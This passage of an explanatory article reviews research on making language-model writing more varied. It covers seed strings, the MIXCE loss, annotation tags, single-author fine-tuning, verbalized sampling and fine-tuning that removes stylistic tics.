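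The evidence from real prose is limited. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and compared five summaries of each article. At equal quality, the larger models trained to predict several tokens at once wrote slightly more varied summaries on one news collection but did not always do so on the other, and smaller models showed no gain. Quality, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, improved more consistently than variety. A summary leaves little room for invention, so stories might show a larger effect. The diffusion model handled only strings of symbols, so its scores don't indicate how predictable a diffusion model's prose would be.

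### A random string before the text

Ordinary sampling adds randomness at every token. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried adding it all at the start. They put a meaningless string of characters, called a seed, in front of each training example, and a new seed in front of each request at test time. The models then produced varied outputs even under greedy decoding, which always gives the same output for the same prompt. Longer seeds produced higher scores. Without seeds, the Gemma model scored close to zero on these tasks even with temperature sampling, because it kept returning the same outputs.

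The seeds were unrelated to the examples they preceded, and the researchers say they do not understand why the method works. One of their conjectures is that a seed lets the model settle on a single idea before it starts, instead of weighing many possible ideas at every token.

With this method, a model trained on next-token loss and decoded greedily still varied its output, so uniform output is not inevitable even when the two are combined. But the method requires special training and has only worked on artificial tasks so far. For GPT-2, its advantage over temperature on two of the tasks depended on top-k truncation, and it did not help the diffusion model.

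Other researchers have tried related ideas on deployed models. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a prompting method called String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings as a source of variety. The paper also proposes a form of reinforcement learning in which explicit tokens specify which of several kinds of answer the model should give.

### A loss that does favour common words

An older change to the objective had the opposite aim. GPT-2's unaltered samples were stranger than human text, and in the 2023 paper on MIXCE, Zhang and colleagues tried to bring them back towards it. With p for human writing and q for the model, their loss is

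−η Σ p log q − (1 − η) Σ q log p

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. The first sum is ordinary next-token loss and the second is reverse cross-entropy, which penalises a model for writing what people would not.

Nobody knows p for English, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the second sum with an approximation. In effect, it multiplies the usual training signal for each token by η + (1 − η)q, where q is the probability the model gives that token. Tokens with a higher q therefore get more weight in training.

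This changes the target as well as the speed of learning. For the novelists' "said", "replied" and "growled", next-token loss is lowest when the model predicts the true frequencies of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. With η at one half, the approximate MIXCE loss is lowest at about 79, 14 and 7 per cent. It therefore mildly favours the most common word, an effect that premise A attributes to next-token loss.

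Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on three kinds of English text, using either the ordinary loss or MIXCE, and sampled from them without truncation. The MIXCE models' text was closer to human text in diversity, and readers preferred it. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers carefully tuned top-p sampling for the ordinary models, which suggests that MIXCE and truncation were removing many of the same unlikely words. A push towards common words can improve a model whose samples are too surprising, but the assistants that people now complain about are too predictable.

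### Keeping the range of pre-training

Supervised fine-tuning caused much of the lost variety in Olmo 3, probably because the examples were narrow. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, designed a method around that explanation. They split the probability of a response into two parts, what it is about and how it is written:

P(response | prompt) = Σ P(subject | prompt) × P(response | prompt, subject)

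The sum runs over all possible subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both parts, so a model that learns to answer helpfully also learns to write about whatever its examples were about. The new method tries to change only the second part:

1. Before pre-training, another language model tags each chunk of text with details such as its topic, location, characters and actions. The new model trains on the tags and the text together, with the tags first.
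2. In fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt, tags for the response and the response itself. The tags do not count towards the loss, so the model has little reason to change how it chooses them.
3. When someone uses the model, it first writes some tags and then a response that fits them. The reader sees only the response.

Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes this way and compared them with models that had ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled every story on eight features, such as its genre and the main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels:

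| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| With tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Trained with tags, but writing without them | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |
| Share of the loss that tags prevented | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The largest model kept 85 per cent of the variety that ordinary fine-tuning removed, which is the figure the paper highlights. The other two sizes kept less, but still more than half. The tags had to be there from the start of training. When Springer and colleagues introduced them only at fine-tuning, the 1B model scored 7.06, slightly above the 6.64 it scored without them.

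Both versions used next-token loss throughout, but they differed in their data and in which tokens counted toward the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss itself makes stories alike.

Quality held up on the measures the researchers used. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.5 points of the ordinary models'. By an automatic judge's ratings, the tagged models' stories were more varied at any given level of quality. The published samples are less impressive. An ordinary model's story is about Alice, who "had a heart as vast as the ocean", while a tagged model's describes a crime wave followed by "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field". The second is less expected. Both come from models far smaller than commercial ones, so neither shows how good such stories could be.

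Springer and colleagues also tested the effect of narrow data, which the Olmo 3 results couldn't isolate because the sets of examples differed in too many ways. They fine-tuned 2.5B models on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, keeping the loss and the number of examples the same. With ordinary fine-tuning, the variety of topics in the models' stories rose and fell with the variety in the data. This effect was much weaker in the tagged models, and it almost vanished when the researchers varied the stories' personas instead of their topics.

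Larger Qwen and Llama base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after the developers' post-training, the larger models were usually the less varied. The same explanation accounts for this reversal, because larger models learn better and so fit narrow examples more closely. In the researchers' own models, more fine-tuning examples also meant less variety. But Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on survey answers and programs from many different people could correct both too little variety and too much.

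### Fine-tuning on one author

Fine-tuning a model on one author's work can also change how readers judge its prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training in creative writing for excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works.

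Readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. There were 28 expert readers, drawn from the writers themselves, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with a college education. This is how often they chose the model's excerpt:

| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on style | 29% | 74% |
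| Experts, on quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, on style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, on quality | 57% | 70% |

The paper mostly reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. For example, it reports the 74 per cent as an odds ratio of 8.16. This ratio divides the model's odds of winning by the person's, which in a choice between two excerpts gives the square of the model's odds. The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the published ratios in the same way.

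Experts disliked the prompted models' prose but preferred the fine-tuned model's, though only modestly on quality. General readers liked both, but they agreed so little that their individual judgements are weak evidence. The prompted results pool three models, while the fine-tuned results come from ChatGPT alone, so the two columns are not perfectly comparable. Matching the results by author helps. Fine-tuning raised readers' preference for the model on quality for 24 of the 30 authors and on style for 29.

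Such fine-tuning still uses next-token prediction, the objective that supposedly makes prose generic, but training on one good writer's books removed much of what experts disliked. Pangram, a program that detects machine writing, flagged 97 per cent of the excerpts from prompted models and 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of the link between detectable machine style and experts' dislike before fine-tuning, and almost none afterwards.

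The results show a gain in judged quality and the loss of recognisable habits, but they don't show what happened to surprisal or to variety between texts. If many people used a model that imitates the same author, their texts could become more alike. The human writers were also imitating someone else's style, so the study doesn't compare the model with the original authors or with writers working in their own voices.

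*Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned in the ordinary way did not match the distribution of their own training data. An extra training step designed to close this gap improved the match by 49 per cent on a statistical measure of the distance between collections of text. It also raised scores for creativity by 164 per cent, coherence by 28 per cent and clarity by 16 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These percentages depend heavily on where the scoring scale starts, but quality and resemblance to the training texts improved together.

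### Asking for several answers at once

Changing only the prompt is the cleanest test of whether a tuned model can still produce the variety missing from its usual responses, because its parameters stay the same. Verbalized sampling, a method from the paper that introduced typicality bias, uses a standard prompt that has the model write five possible responses to each request, give each one a probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. In a variation, the model must sample from the tails, so that every response has a stated probability below 0.10.

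Zhang and colleagues argue that the effect arises because the most typical reply depends on the kind of request. If the prompt asks for a coffee joke, the most typical reply is one particular joke. If it asks for five, the reply is a list of different jokes, and if it also asks for probabilities, they roughly reflect how common each joke was in pre-training. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged ten attempts, the results were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text (KL divergence 0.12). When asked directly for a state, models kept naming California and Texas. This fits the finding by Jang and colleagues that GPT-4o could describe distributions it was unable to sample from.

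For poems, stories and jokes, the method made a model's answers differ in meaning 1.6 to 2.1 times as much as a direct request did. It recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, and more capable models gained more. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt increased diversity further. On poems, two more elaborate versions of the method came close to the best tested combination of diversity and judged quality. Quality fell when the researchers asked for too many responses at once, so the prompt asks for only five and they repeat it to get more.

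The probabilities may matter less than the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for every answer the model could think of, on simple questions with many right answers. These are the shares of possible answers that appeared among the first 100:

| | Llama, 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92% | 93% |
| The same, with probabilities | 94% | 87% |
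| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89% | 78% |

Adding probabilities did help slightly when the instructions were in the system prompt, where the original method puts them. Coverage rose from 83 to 89 per cent for Llama and from 76 to 78 per cent for GPT-4o. Either way, the models gave most of the answers without any mention of probability. These were factual lists, though, so the result may not carry over to stories.

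Prompting also restored only some of the lost variety in tests by Springer and colleagues. They asked tuned models to brainstorm ideas before writing, or to write several stories in one response and make them varied. The second approach helped more, but the tuned models' stories still varied less than those of their base versions.

Variety within a list is also different from variety across users. Suppose a model always answers a request for a coffee joke with the same joke, and a request for five with the same five. If each person picks one of the five at random, two people will get the same joke one time in five instead of every time. If everyone picks the first on the list, they will all still get the same joke. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* similarly argues that existing methods offer one uniform kind of creativity to everyone who asks a similar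 question. It proposes a new decoding rule to keep the model producing distinct ideas.

### Removing familiar habits

Some developers now sell or give away models meant to write less like an assistant. In *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (August 2026), the newsletter Every reviewed one from a new laboratory that blames training for the sameness of AI prose. The reviewer described the usual signs of that sameness, such as "not X, but Y" and short closing sentences that say that something matters, and found the new model's writing less predictable but "not necessarily any better".

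*Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (Kannike, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on 161 answers chosen to avoid these tics. A program measured progress using a weighted count of tics per 1,000 words. Human writing usually scores below 15.

On 40 prompts that the model had not seen in training, its score fell from 121 to 12.5, and it used no dashes. It still answered all 30 factual test questions correctly. An earlier version had scored even better, at 9.9, but wrote badly. It produced opinion pieces that took no position, invented studies, and began joining sentences with ", which". To fix this, Kannike added a second filter that checked whether each answer did what the prompt asked. The released model avoids the worst of these faults, but Kannike calls its voice "plain to the point of flat".
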